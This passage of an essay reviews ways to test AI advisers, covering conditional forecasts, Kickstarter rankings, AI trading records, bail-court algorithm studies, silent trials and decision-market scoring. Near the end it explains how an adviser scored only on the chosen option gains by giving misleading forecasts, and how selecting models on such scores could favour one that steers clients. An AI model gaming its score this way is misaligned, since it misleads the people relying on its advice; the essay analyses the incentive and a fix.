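Finally, the simulators are simpler than the real world, and models have probably read about all three. A simulator's designers also decide what can go wrong in it. A company could simulate a foreign market and replay an expansion into it thousands of times, but stock would run short only if the designers had made that possible. A high score would then show that the adviser agrees with the designers about how the market works.

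### Real conditional questions and past policies

There is less evidence about conditional ("what-if") questions on real events. Alexander reports that in about late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts. The cause seemed to be that the systems, strangely, didn't fully understand what a conditional question means. Researchers there expect them to improve gradually. This account is second-hand and gives no figures.

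Alexander also argues that the simulations are informative despite their simplicity, because the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional questions could be similar in games and real events, even if real events are harder to forecast. The Freeciv results show no such drop, as the models' average excess Brier score was 0.141 on ordinary questions and 0.119 on those asked after a fact was revealed. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions, but it fits the view that newer models understand conditional questions better.

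Past policies can also supply answers, because economists have estimated the effects of many of them from randomized trials or from natural comparisons between places with and without the policy. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) turned 40 such findings into questions for four models. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five sets of instructions, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were right.

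That figure overstates the models' skill. Fourteen of the questions asked for a yes or no, and the models got 98.7% of those right, but the answer to at least 13 of the 14 was no. The other 26 asked whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. The models got 69.3% of these right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of these harder questions right, while GPT-4.1 got 51.7%.

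Some of the hardest cases had surprising results. When a group of daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Only 39% of the models' answers on this case were right. The models did about as badly (38%) on whether laws that let people carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. According to the answer key they do, but economists still argue about it, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

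Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On the 26 harder questions, the models scored 72% with a plain question, 93% with instructions to reason step by step, and 53% with instructions to answer as experienced econometricians. Accuracy fell to 34%, about the level of guessing, when the question mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. Executives who ask for advice often reveal what they or their consultants already think, so a test with neutral questions could overstate the quality of the advice they will get.

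These results may also reflect memory, since the study deliberately used prominent findings that were probably in the models' training data. The study found no link between a finding's citation count and the models' accuracy, which is some evidence against simple recall. But with only 40 findings, all well known, it could easily have missed a real link. The models also had to predict only the direction of each effect, and the Freeciv models usually got the direction right but the size wrong. A better test would have models forecast the size of a policy's effect while the trial is still running.

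## Live tests on new ventures and in markets

Crowdfunding shows testers within weeks how much support new ventures attract. On Kickstarter, entrepreneurs describe a product they want to make, and anyone can pledge money towards it until a fixed deadline. An AI system can rank the projects while their campaigns are still running, which makes the test prospective. The tester then sees how much every project raised, including those the system would have turned down. This avoids the problem of selective labels found in a real investor's record, which covers only the ventures the investor backed.

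### Ranking thirty Kickstarter projects

Csaszar and colleagues took 30 American technology projects that launched after the training cutoffs of the models they planned to test. GPT-5 summarized each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out names, funding goals and the money raised so far. Nineteen models then read the summaries two at a time and predicted which project would raise more. Each model compared every project with every other one twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank. The researchers collected the predictions over three days in autumn 2025 and put them in a public archive before the results were known.

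The researchers also tested 346 managers and three investors. The managers, recruited online, made three comparisons each, and the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking. The investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with experience in fields such as banking or venture capital, ranked all 30 projects on paper. They worked on camera so that they couldn't consult an AI system.

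| Evaluator | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Combining rankings rarely helped. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone. The top three models combined reached about 0.69. Only Gemini and GPT-5 mini did better as a pair, with 0.77, and chance could easily explain that gain. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people who check a better system's answers make them worse. But the people in this study never saw the models' answers, so the result is evidence against averaging the two rankings but not against letting a manager read a model's analysis and overrule it for a good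 reason.

### How much thirty outcomes can show

The 870 comparisons all depend on the same 30 outcomes. If one project unexpectedly becomes popular, the right answer changes in many of its 58 comparisons at once. The uncertainty in the correlation therefore depends on the number of projects. Statisticians usually estimate it by converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of projects. For r = 0.74 and n = 30, z is 0.95 and its standard error is 0.19. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.57 to 1.33, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.5 to 0.87. Someone who mistook the 870 comparisons for independent outcomes would get an interval of 0.71 to 0.77.

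The best investor's interval is even wider, from about 0.11 to 0.70. Because the model and the investor ranked the same projects, it is better to test the difference between them directly. Csaszar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.063 for that difference, which is suggestive evidence that the best model beat the best investor. The evidence that it beat the pooled managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). However, the managers had only about 15 minutes for their three comparisons, and the consent form described the accuracy bonus as depending on agreement with the crowd.

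The researchers also learned which model was best only after the campaigns closed. An organization choosing a model in October 2025 would have had little reason to pick Gemini over its rivals. The 19 models had an average correlation of 0.51, only slightly above the best investor's. Model size and general reputation were poor guides, since Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom and the smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest. No crowd or human-AI team beat the best model, but that comparison has the same weakness because the best model was identified afterwards.

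A second round with 26 new projects gives a fairer estimate. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63 and GPT-5 mini's to 0.49. Some of the decline was expected, because more of the new projects raised almost nothing, which made their order close to arbitrary. The models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.54, so first-round results partly predicted second-round results. No people took part in the second round.

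Simply predicting that every physical product will raise more than every software product does nearly as well as the best model. Of the first 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were software. This rule gives a correlation of 0.63 in the first round and 0.58 in the second. If a coin flip decides pairs of the same kind, the rule orders 69% of the first round's pairs correctly, more than the best investor did. The rule is easy to find once the results are in, but applying it requires no judgment about any particular venture.

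Gemini's rankings probably relied on more than this rule. If it followed the rule whenever it compared a product with an app, it must have ordered about 71% of the remaining pairs correctly to reach 79% overall. A buyer learns more from a model's lead over a simple rule than from its lead over rushed managers.

### Money raised and later success

Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures correctly. The 30 projects raised between $10 and $481,926. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also compared the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks with the total for the five projects that raised the most. The picks of twelve evaluators raised more than 83% of that total, and those of all the others raised less than half.

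The gap is so large because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's money. The score depends almost entirely on whether an evaluator put both in its top five. The pooled managers captured 85% and the best investor only 50%, although the investor had ranked the projects better overall. Two projects are too few to show whether the managers or the investor was better at finding big successes.

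Money raised is also only an early sign of success. A campaign can raise $400,000 and then lose money because the product costs more to make than its creators expected. Target's Canadian stores attracted more customers than expected in their first days, but the company later closed them all.

A model trained on a lot of human writing may be good at predicting whether backers will like a pitch, but the success of a market entry depends much more on how well the company carries it out. Csaszar and colleagues recommend AI rankings mainly for early screening, such as sorting the pitches that reach a venture fund. That seems reasonable because people can still examine the highly ranked projects before they invest, though they may never look at a good one that the model ranks low.

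### Profits as a track record

A system can get a good Brier score in a forecasting tournament by copying market prices, but it can't earn trading profits that way, because a trader who agrees with every price has no reason to bet. A long record of profits is therefore evidence that a system has information or insight that other traders lack.

In the summer of 2026, a founder of Preseen told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and its rival Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders but cites no audit of either claim. Audited results from AI forecasters seem to be rare or nonexistent.

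If Preseen's claim is true, luck is an unlikely explanation. If Kalshi's prices were always right, every bet would break even on average before fees, so an account that started with $35 would have an expected value of $35 whichever bets its owner chose. Because the account can't fall below zero, its chance of ever reaching $2 million would be at most 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck would be a plausible explanation only if tens of thousands of people had tried something similar.

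An auditor would still need to check that nobody added money to the account after trading began. The profit could also reflect speed more than judgment, since a program can read the news and trade before most people have seen it. Alexander thinks AI traders benefit from being faster and more diligent than people and from being able to bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, because Kalshi offers a limited amount of easy money and the AI had already taken it.

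Evidence on average accuracy is less favourable to AI systems. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* describes a study in which Kalshi's own researchers found a Brier score of about 0.09 for its prices three months before a market closed. That is on par with superforecasters and better than leading AI models, though the comparison is loose because the questions differ. On ForecastBench, too, no entry beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of entries. But a system that is less accurate than the market on average can still make money by betting only where it has found a mistake in the price.

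FutureSearch publishes a much more detailed record, including its losses. Its results up to 10 or 11 August 2026 were:

| Account | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, simulated | 5 August 2025 | +27.5% (S&P 500 index: +23.5%) |
| Kalshi, simulated | 26 February 2026 | +49.8% |
| Kalshi, real money | 9 June 2026 | +5.9% |
| Polymarket, simulated | 24 April 2026 | −19.6% |

The real-money account had no settled bets yet. The two simulated prediction-market accounts each won about 53% of their settled bets, but one gained half its starting value and the other lost a fifth. Win rate is a poor guide to profit because a winning bet on a likely event pays much less than a winning bet on an unlikely one.

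The three prediction-market accounts had gained a combined $36,118, and a single bet earned $26,609. FutureSearch's system gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning the election for mayor of Seoul, while the market price implied 90%. A contract that paid $1 if Chong didn't win therefore cost 10 cents but was worth 13 cents by the system's estimate. The simulation bought 29,566 of these contracts, and FutureSearch records that Chong lost. By the system's own forecast, the bet had an expected profit of only about $887, so the rest of the gain was luck.

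For the share portfolio, FutureSearch's system estimated what each company in the S&P 500 was worth. In each industry, the portfolio then bought shares in the most undervalued company and bet against the bottom half. The result leaves out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them. In *The New Quant*, a survey of language models in trading, Fu (2025) finds that studies report costs inconsistently and recommends that they also report how much money a strategy can handle, since large trades move prices.

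The portfolio gained an estimated 10.9% a year beyond what the general rise in share prices explains. But FutureSearch's volatility figures imply a standard error of about 13 percentage points on its estimate, so the extra return could easily be due to chance.

### How long a profitable record has to be

Investors commonly judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. In *The Sharpe Ratio Efficient Frontier* (2012), David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado calculate how many periods of returns a trader needs to show that this ratio is above some benchmark. They call this the minimum track record length:

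n = 1 + [1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²] × [Z/(SR − SR*)]².

n is the number of periods, such as months, and SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period. SR* is the benchmark Sharpe ratio, which is zero when testing whether the trader has any skill. Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The skewness of the returns, γ₃, is zero if gains and losses are symmetrical and negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Their kurtosis, γ₄, measures how often extreme returns occur and is 3 for a normal distribution.

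Suppose a system has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and normally distributed monthly returns. Its monthly ratio is 1/√12, or 0.289, so with a benchmark of zero,

n = 1 + [1 + 0.5 × 0.289²] × (1.645/0.289)² ≈ 35 months.

A system with a ratio of 0.5 would need about 11 years. Thirty-five months is enough only if the observed ratio reaches 1, and a system whose true ratio is 1 will fall short of that about half the time by bad luck. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take more than six years.

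Testing can take even longer when returns aren't normally distributed. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it takes 58 months instead of 35. Returns are negatively skewed for a trader who mostly buys contracts on near-certain events for 95 cents each, because the trader makes a small profit almost every time and occasionally loses the whole stake. An adviser on strategy could have a similar record, with many modest successes before one very expensive mistake.

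A share portfolio's good record can change quickly. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 as of May 2026, when the portfolio was about nine months old. The formula requires about six months for a ratio that high, so the record seemed long enough. By August the ratio had fallen to 1.45, which requires about 18 months, but the portfolio was only a year old. The formula assumes that monthly returns are independent and come from the same distribution. It also doesn't account for someone checking the record repeatedly and announcing the result when it looks good.

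A benchmark of zero is also too easy to beat in a year when most shares rose. The S&P 500 had a ratio of 1.51 over the same period, so a record with a ratio of 1.45, however long, would not be enough to show better performance than the index.

### The best of a hundred unskilled systems

Suppose a company tries 100 trading systems, none of which has any skill, and reports only the best one. On average, five of the 100 will pass a significance test at the 5% level by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

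The best system's record will also look impressive. Without skill, the annual Sharpe ratio observed over T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The following table gives the expected ratio of the best system, assuming independent bets:

| Unskilled systems tried | After 1 year | After 35 months | After 5 years |
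|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

After 35 months, the best of 100 unskilled systems will typically have a ratio of 1.5, while a ratio of 1 would be convincing for a single system. To keep the overall risk of a false success at 5%, the tester has to raise Z from 1.645 to about 3.28. A system with an observed ratio of 1 then needs about 136 months of testing instead of 35. The correction is often smaller when the systems are versions of one model, because they make many of the same bets and so count as fewer than 100 independent systems.

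A buyer usually doesn't know how many systems a supplier tried. Nobody counts the people whose AI lost its first $35, and they have little reason to report it. The same problem arises in tournaments, such as one that Wilson reports had 274 bots. A supplier can solve it by listing every system before the test starts and publishing all the results. Otherwise, a buyer can ignore the winner's past results and retest it on new questions, as Csaszar and colleagues did with their second set of projects.

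### What trading leaves out

Even an audited trading profit over many years would be evidence of a narrower skill than strategic judgment. A trader can make many small bets, learn the results quickly and get out of most of them at any time. In 2011, an investor who doubted Target's plan to expand into Canada could have bet against its shares and closed the bet a week later, but Target's board couldn't leave Canada that soon after signing the leases.

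Traders can also choose their questions. In February 2026, FutureSearch described how its Kalshi system scans about 3,500 events and keeps only those where FutureSearch expects to have an advantage. The system drops sports and cryptocurrency, where specialists know more, and events whose outcome insiders may already know. A company's board has less choice, since it may have to decide whether to enter Canada even if Walmart understands that market better.

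In one run, the system made forecasts on 153 questions. A company making four strategic decisions a year would take 38 years to make that many. But the forecasts weren't independent. Five of the 30 that differed most from the market's were about whether the United States would acquire or control Greenland, so they were likely to be right or wrong together.

A profitable trade doesn't require an accurate view of the business either. FutureSearch's system valued Ford at $167 billion, nearly four times its market value, but the portfolio held a bet against Ford and shares in General Motors, which looked even cheaper. If Ford's shares do worse than General Motors', the portfolio can profit from the pair even if both valuations are far too high. The valuations rest on forecasts of revenue and profit margins through 2035, most of which nobody can check yet. A year of share prices shows only whether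 other investors came closer to the system's assessment.

A strategic decision is meant to change what happens, whereas a small bet hardly affects the event it is about. Someone betting on whether Target would leave Canada needed only to forecast that event well. The board had to forecast how staying, leaving or keeping only the best stores would each affect Target's profits, and no market pays out on the options a company rejects.

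## Running an algorithm beside human decision-makers in bail courts

An organization can also test an AI system on the organization's own decisions, without acting on the system's advice. The system receives the same information as the people who decide, and its recommendations go into a log that those people can't see. Engineers call this shadow deployment, and hospitals call it a silent trial.

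Suppose a hospital wants a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. During a silent trial, the model processes each patient's temperature, blood tests and other data as they arrive, but no doctor sees its warnings. After some months, researchers compare the logged warnings with the diagnoses.

The hospital learns whether blood tests reach the model in time for a useful warning, how many warnings a nurse would get per shift, and whether a model trained on earlier patients is still accurate for current ones. A backtest on old records can't reliably show these things. As in any prospective test, the model can't have read about the outcomes. The test also doesn't harm patients if the model performs badly.

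But treatment can distort the comparison. If a doctor gives a patient antibiotics early and sepsis never develops, the model's warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have been correct. The trial also can't show whether doctors would respond sensibly to the warnings.

Comparing the model's advice with the doctors' decisions doesn't solve this. A model that agrees with the doctors 95% of the time may be repeating their mistakes. When they disagree, researchers can see only the outcome of the doctor's choice. If a doctor sends home a patient whom the model would have admitted, researchers can check how the patient did at home. But if the doctor admits a patient whom the model would have sent home, they can't observe whether the patient would have been fine there. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in bail courts.

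### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Court records have the selective labels problem because they show how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers, but it had repayment data only for the loans they had approved:

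| Loan officer | AI system | What the lender finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approves | Refuses | Whether the borrower repays, and so whether the AI was right to refuse |
| Refuses | Approves | Nothing |
| Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

The lender could therefore check the AI's decisions where it was stricter than the officers but not where it was more generous. D'Amour points out that the two kinds of mistake also hurt different people. Bad loans cost the lender money, while wrongly refused loans mostly hurt the applicants and don't show up in the data as mistakes.

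Measuring accuracy only on released defendants can make an algorithm look much better than it is. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm correctly predicts the behaviour of 85% of those 700. Its accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 59.5%, if it was wrong about all 300 jailed defendants, to 89.5%, if it was right about all of them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that missing outcomes also affect regulation. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a developer's documentation may leave out the people for whom accuracy matters most, such as defendants who were denied bail and would not have reoffended.

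### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around the problem in records from New York City. Cases there go to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records therefore show how some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after release.

Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 80, of whom 16 miss a court date. Strict judges release 70, of whom 12 miss one. By jailing ten more people, the strict judges prevented four missed dates. The researchers can have an algorithm choose ten people to jail from the 80 the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known. If seven of those ten had missed court, the algorithm would have prevented seven missed dates by jailing the same number of people. Choosing ten at random would have prevented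 only two.

This comparison tests which defendants an algorithm would jail besides those lenient judges already jail. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone even the lenient judges had jailed.

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation in which the algorithm replaced the judges. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In a court that jails 30 of every 100 defendants, a 41.9% reduction would mean jailing about 17. "Crime" here means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. But the gains extended to all categories of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

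The simulation required stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. These estimates are too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The simulation also assumes that the court would always follow the algorithm, so it is evidence about full delegation, not about advice that judges may ignore.

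In later research, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This shows that many judges could make better predictions, but not that a given algorithm would.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an algorithm's advice in a working court. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, can use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, based on age and criminal history. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay it and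 are released.

The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim.

This design lets researchers compare the judge's errors with and without advice, even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Because the split is random, about the same number in each half, N, would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 600 of these people with recommendations and 580 without them, so N − 600 people in one half and N − 580 in the other face unnecessary bail. The difference is 20 whatever N is, so the recommendations spare 20 people unnecessary bail.

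In the actual trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's overall error rate. Seeing the formula's recommendation led the judge to agree with it more often, in 75.5% of cases compared with 69.9% otherwise. But the rates of unnecessary bail and of releases followed by a new arrest hardly changed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the formula replaced the judge. No defendant in the trial had a case decided by the formula alone, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. An earlier version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the number of cases in the half without advice:

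| | Formula recommends release | Formula recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Outcomes are known for the 195 defendants whom only the judge would release, but not for the 89 whom only the formula would release. About a quarter of all defendants in the study were arrested for a new crime. If that rate held for the 195, the formula was right about 49 of them and would have required unnecessary bail from the other 146. Even if none of the 89 would have been arrested, which would make the judge's bail unnecessary for all of them, the formula would still have required unnecessary bail from 57 more defendants than the judge did.

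By the same figures, the formula would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge in total. It would have made 97 more on the 195 known cases, and could have made anywhere from 89 fewer to 89 more on the other 89. Chance could easily explain a difference of 8, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two made fewer errors overall.

The study's own estimates, which also use the other half of the trial and facts about each defendant, give a similar result. The formula clearly required more unnecessary bail than the judge. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge did clearly better if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Many people would consider the new arrest worse, and on that view the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the formula did better. The formula was not clearly better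 at any weighting the researchers tried.

They repeated the exercise with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, which received the same facts as the formula. Llama 3 also required more unnecessary bail than the judge in every group of defendants they examined. This is weak evidence about current AI systems, which are far more capable. Llama 3 also had no access to the hearing, where the judge could learn things that weren't in the file.

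### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, suggest that most judges would do better to follow the algorithm. They examined a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often overrule it. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and the number of releases had stayed the same.

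That requires estimating what would have happened if people whom the judges jailed, but the algorithm would have released, had been released. The researchers based these estimates on differences between judges, who again received cases almost at random. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending this trend suggests that if everyone in the group were released, 12% would commit misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in other ways.

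Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose at random which recommendations to overrule.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records, so an organization couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

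Organizations often keep a person in charge to guard against an AI system's mistakes. In this city, judges usually made decisions worse when they overruled the algorithm, although a few improved on it considerably. An organization that lets managers overrule an AI adviser would need to record their overrides and the results to learn which managers improve on its advice.

### Why the studies disagree

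Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the algorithms and the courts. The New York researchers trained their algorithm on a large set of local records, while Dane County, Wisconsin, used a simple formula. The judges also differed, and the Wisconsin study describes the same judge deciding with and without advice. If judges vary as much as Angelova and colleagues found, an algorithm compared with only one judge could look poor or excellent depending on how good that judge is.

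How the studies measured errors may matter even more. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies compared judges and algorithms at the same release rate, which tests only how well each can tell risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin study used the formula's recommendations as they stood. Among the 943 defendants whose cases the judge decided without seeing the formula's advice, the formula recommended cash bail for 344, or 36%, while the judge required it from 238, or 25%. Some of the formula's unnecessary bail recommendations may come from this stricter cutoff and not from ranking defendants poorly. With a cutoff that recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants, the formula might have matched the judge or done better.

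Both kinds of result can therefore be true. An AI system could rank ten possible foreign markets in the right order and still lose a company a lot of money by recommending the top eight when only three would be profitable. A company that lets the system decide has to test its recommendations, including where it sets the cutoff, but one that only wants a ranking can set the cutoff itself.

People may also care about things the data don't record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how algorithms predict what is easy to measure, such as the cost of a patient's care, when the people using them care about something broader, such as medical need. A judge might release a parent so that a child has someone at home. If the parent is later arrested, the release appears in the data as a mistake.

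Angelova and colleagues have good reason to score bail judges on misconduct alone, since the law allows judges to consider only that risk. Their results also held under several definitions of misconduct. But a company's board is not restricted to one goal. It might enter a market at a loss to keep a rival out, and an adviser scored on profit would then appear to have been right to oppose the plan.

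The Wisconsin study has another limitation, which its researchers acknowledge. They count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again after release without it. But some defendants would be arrested again with or without cash bail, so requiring it doesn't prevent the new arrest. To know whether a decision was right, the researchers would need the outcomes both with and without cash bail, as with any causal forecast.

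Bail should be one of the easier places to find out whether an algorithm has better judgment than people. Courts decide thousands of similar cases, outcomes are known within months, and judges often receive cases nearly at random. Yet studies disagree on whether to prefer the judge or the algorithm. A company considering an AI adviser should therefore be cautious when a supplier claims that its system outperformed managers elsewhere, under a different definition of success.

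### Sealing the AI's advice before each vote

A company could run a silent trial of an AI system on its own strategic decisions. Before each vote, its strategy committee would give the system the same papers the members read, and someone would seal the system's recommendation in a dated file. The members would vote without seeing the recommendation, so it couldn't influence them, and the seal would prevent anyone from rewriting it later.

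Suppose that after 50 decisions, the AI turns out to have agreed with the committee 80% of the time. In those 40 cases, both were right or both were wrong, so they can't show which has better judgment. Only the other ten can. If the AI was right in eight of the ten, the probability of doing at least that well by flipping coins is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.055,

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine and ten right. That narrowly misses the usual 5% level, after more than 12 years at four decisions a year. An AI that is right in 60% of disagreements would need 153 of them by the earlier calculation, or about 765 decisions in all.

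The calculation also assumes that the committee can see who was right in each disagreement. Suppose it approved 30 of the 50 proposals, including eight that the AI opposed, and rejected 20, including two that the AI favoured. The two rejected ventures never happened, so only eight disagreements have results. If six of those eight ventures failed, the AI was right about those six, but an adviser that opposed every proposal would have been too. Because the AI opposed the venture in every disagreement with a visible result, those results can't show whether it has good judgment or is just pessimistic.

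Suppose 11 of the 22 approved ventures that the AI supported failed. Their failure rate would then be 50%, compared with 75% for the approved ventures that it opposed, which suggests that the AI could tell bad ventures from good ones. But a split at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time even if the AI's advice had no connection with the results.

The record is also lopsided, like the lender's. If the AI is bolder than the committee, nearly all their disagreements are about ventures the committee rejects, so the company learns almost nothing about how those ventures would have turned out.

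To test whether reading the advice improves decisions, the committee could also copy the Wisconsin design and open the file before a randomly chosen half of its votes. But with 25 votes in each group and about half of them turning out well, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the committee could detect only a very large improvement.

A silent trial is more useful for finding basic faults. Within months, the company can see whether the AI gives different advice when it receives the same papers twice, or invents figures. Either fault would be reason enough not to delegate, though the absence of both wouldn't show that the advice is good.

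### Choosing at random to score advice

A tester with a replayable simulation can run both options, but a company can try only one. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option and an organization uses the forecasts to choose. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score work well for elections or sporting events because a forecast doesn't normally affect the result. Chen and Kash examine what happens when an organization picks one of the options being forecast in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*.

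When only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, an adviser can improve its score by giving bad advice. Suppose a board will enter market A or market B, whichever the adviser says is more likely to succeed. The adviser believes that A has a 60% chance and B only 10%. If it says so, the board enters A, and the adviser's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead gives A a 5% chance, the board enters B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast about A doesn't hurt the adviser's score because nobody scores it.

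A supplier that trains or selects language models on scores like these could end up with one that steers clients towards predictable options, even if nobody intends this and the model has no goal of manipulating its score.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how to remove this incentive. The board reads the forecasts and then chooses at random, with known odds. The odds can strongly favour the better-looking option but must give every option some chance. The board then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option it drew. If the favoured market has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the score is multiplied by about 1.11 when the board draws the favoured market and by ten when it draws the other.

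On average, the weights cancel the odds. If S is the expected score for the favoured market and T the expected score for the other, the adviser can expect

0.9 × (S / 0.9) + 0.1 × (T / 0.1) = S + T.

Both forecasts now count fully, whichever market the board is likely to enter, and the adviser can no longer gain by misleading it:

| Adviser's forecasts | Expected score if the board always follows them | Expected score with a 90/10 draw and weights |
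|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 60%, B 10% | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 |
| Misleading: A 5%, B 10% | 0.09 | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 |

The misleading forecast gets the better (lower) score when the board always follows the advice, but the worse one when it uses the draw.

A company can use the same weights to compare its committee with an AI adviser. Suppose they disagree 100 times, and each time a random draw selects the committee's choice with 90% probability and the AI's with 10%. The company follows the committee 90 times, with 54 successes, and the AI ten times, with seven successes. Dividing each number of successes by the matching probability gives estimates of 54/0.9 = 60 successes if the company had always followed the committee and 7/0.1 = 70 if it had always followed the AI. Unlike in the silent trial, the company sees results for options the committee would have rejected.

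The estimate for the AI is very uncertain because each success counts as ten. With one fewer success, the AI would only have tied with the committee. In the earlier example of 50 decisions, there were only ten disagreements, so the company would follow the AI about once, with a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never following it. Reducing the chance of following the AI to 1% would make bad choices rarer, but each result would then count a hundred times. A 50% chance would give much more reliable estimates, but the company would have to go against its committee in about half of the disagreements.

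*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the draw by scoring experts on an observable proxy for the options' results. The scores then don't depend on the choice, so the organization can pick the option that looks best. For example, a retailer deciding whether to enter a market might score forecasts of how a competitor's stores perform there, which it can observe whether or not it enters. But the scores are only as informative as the proxy, and Walmart's results in Canada would have been a poor guide to Target's.

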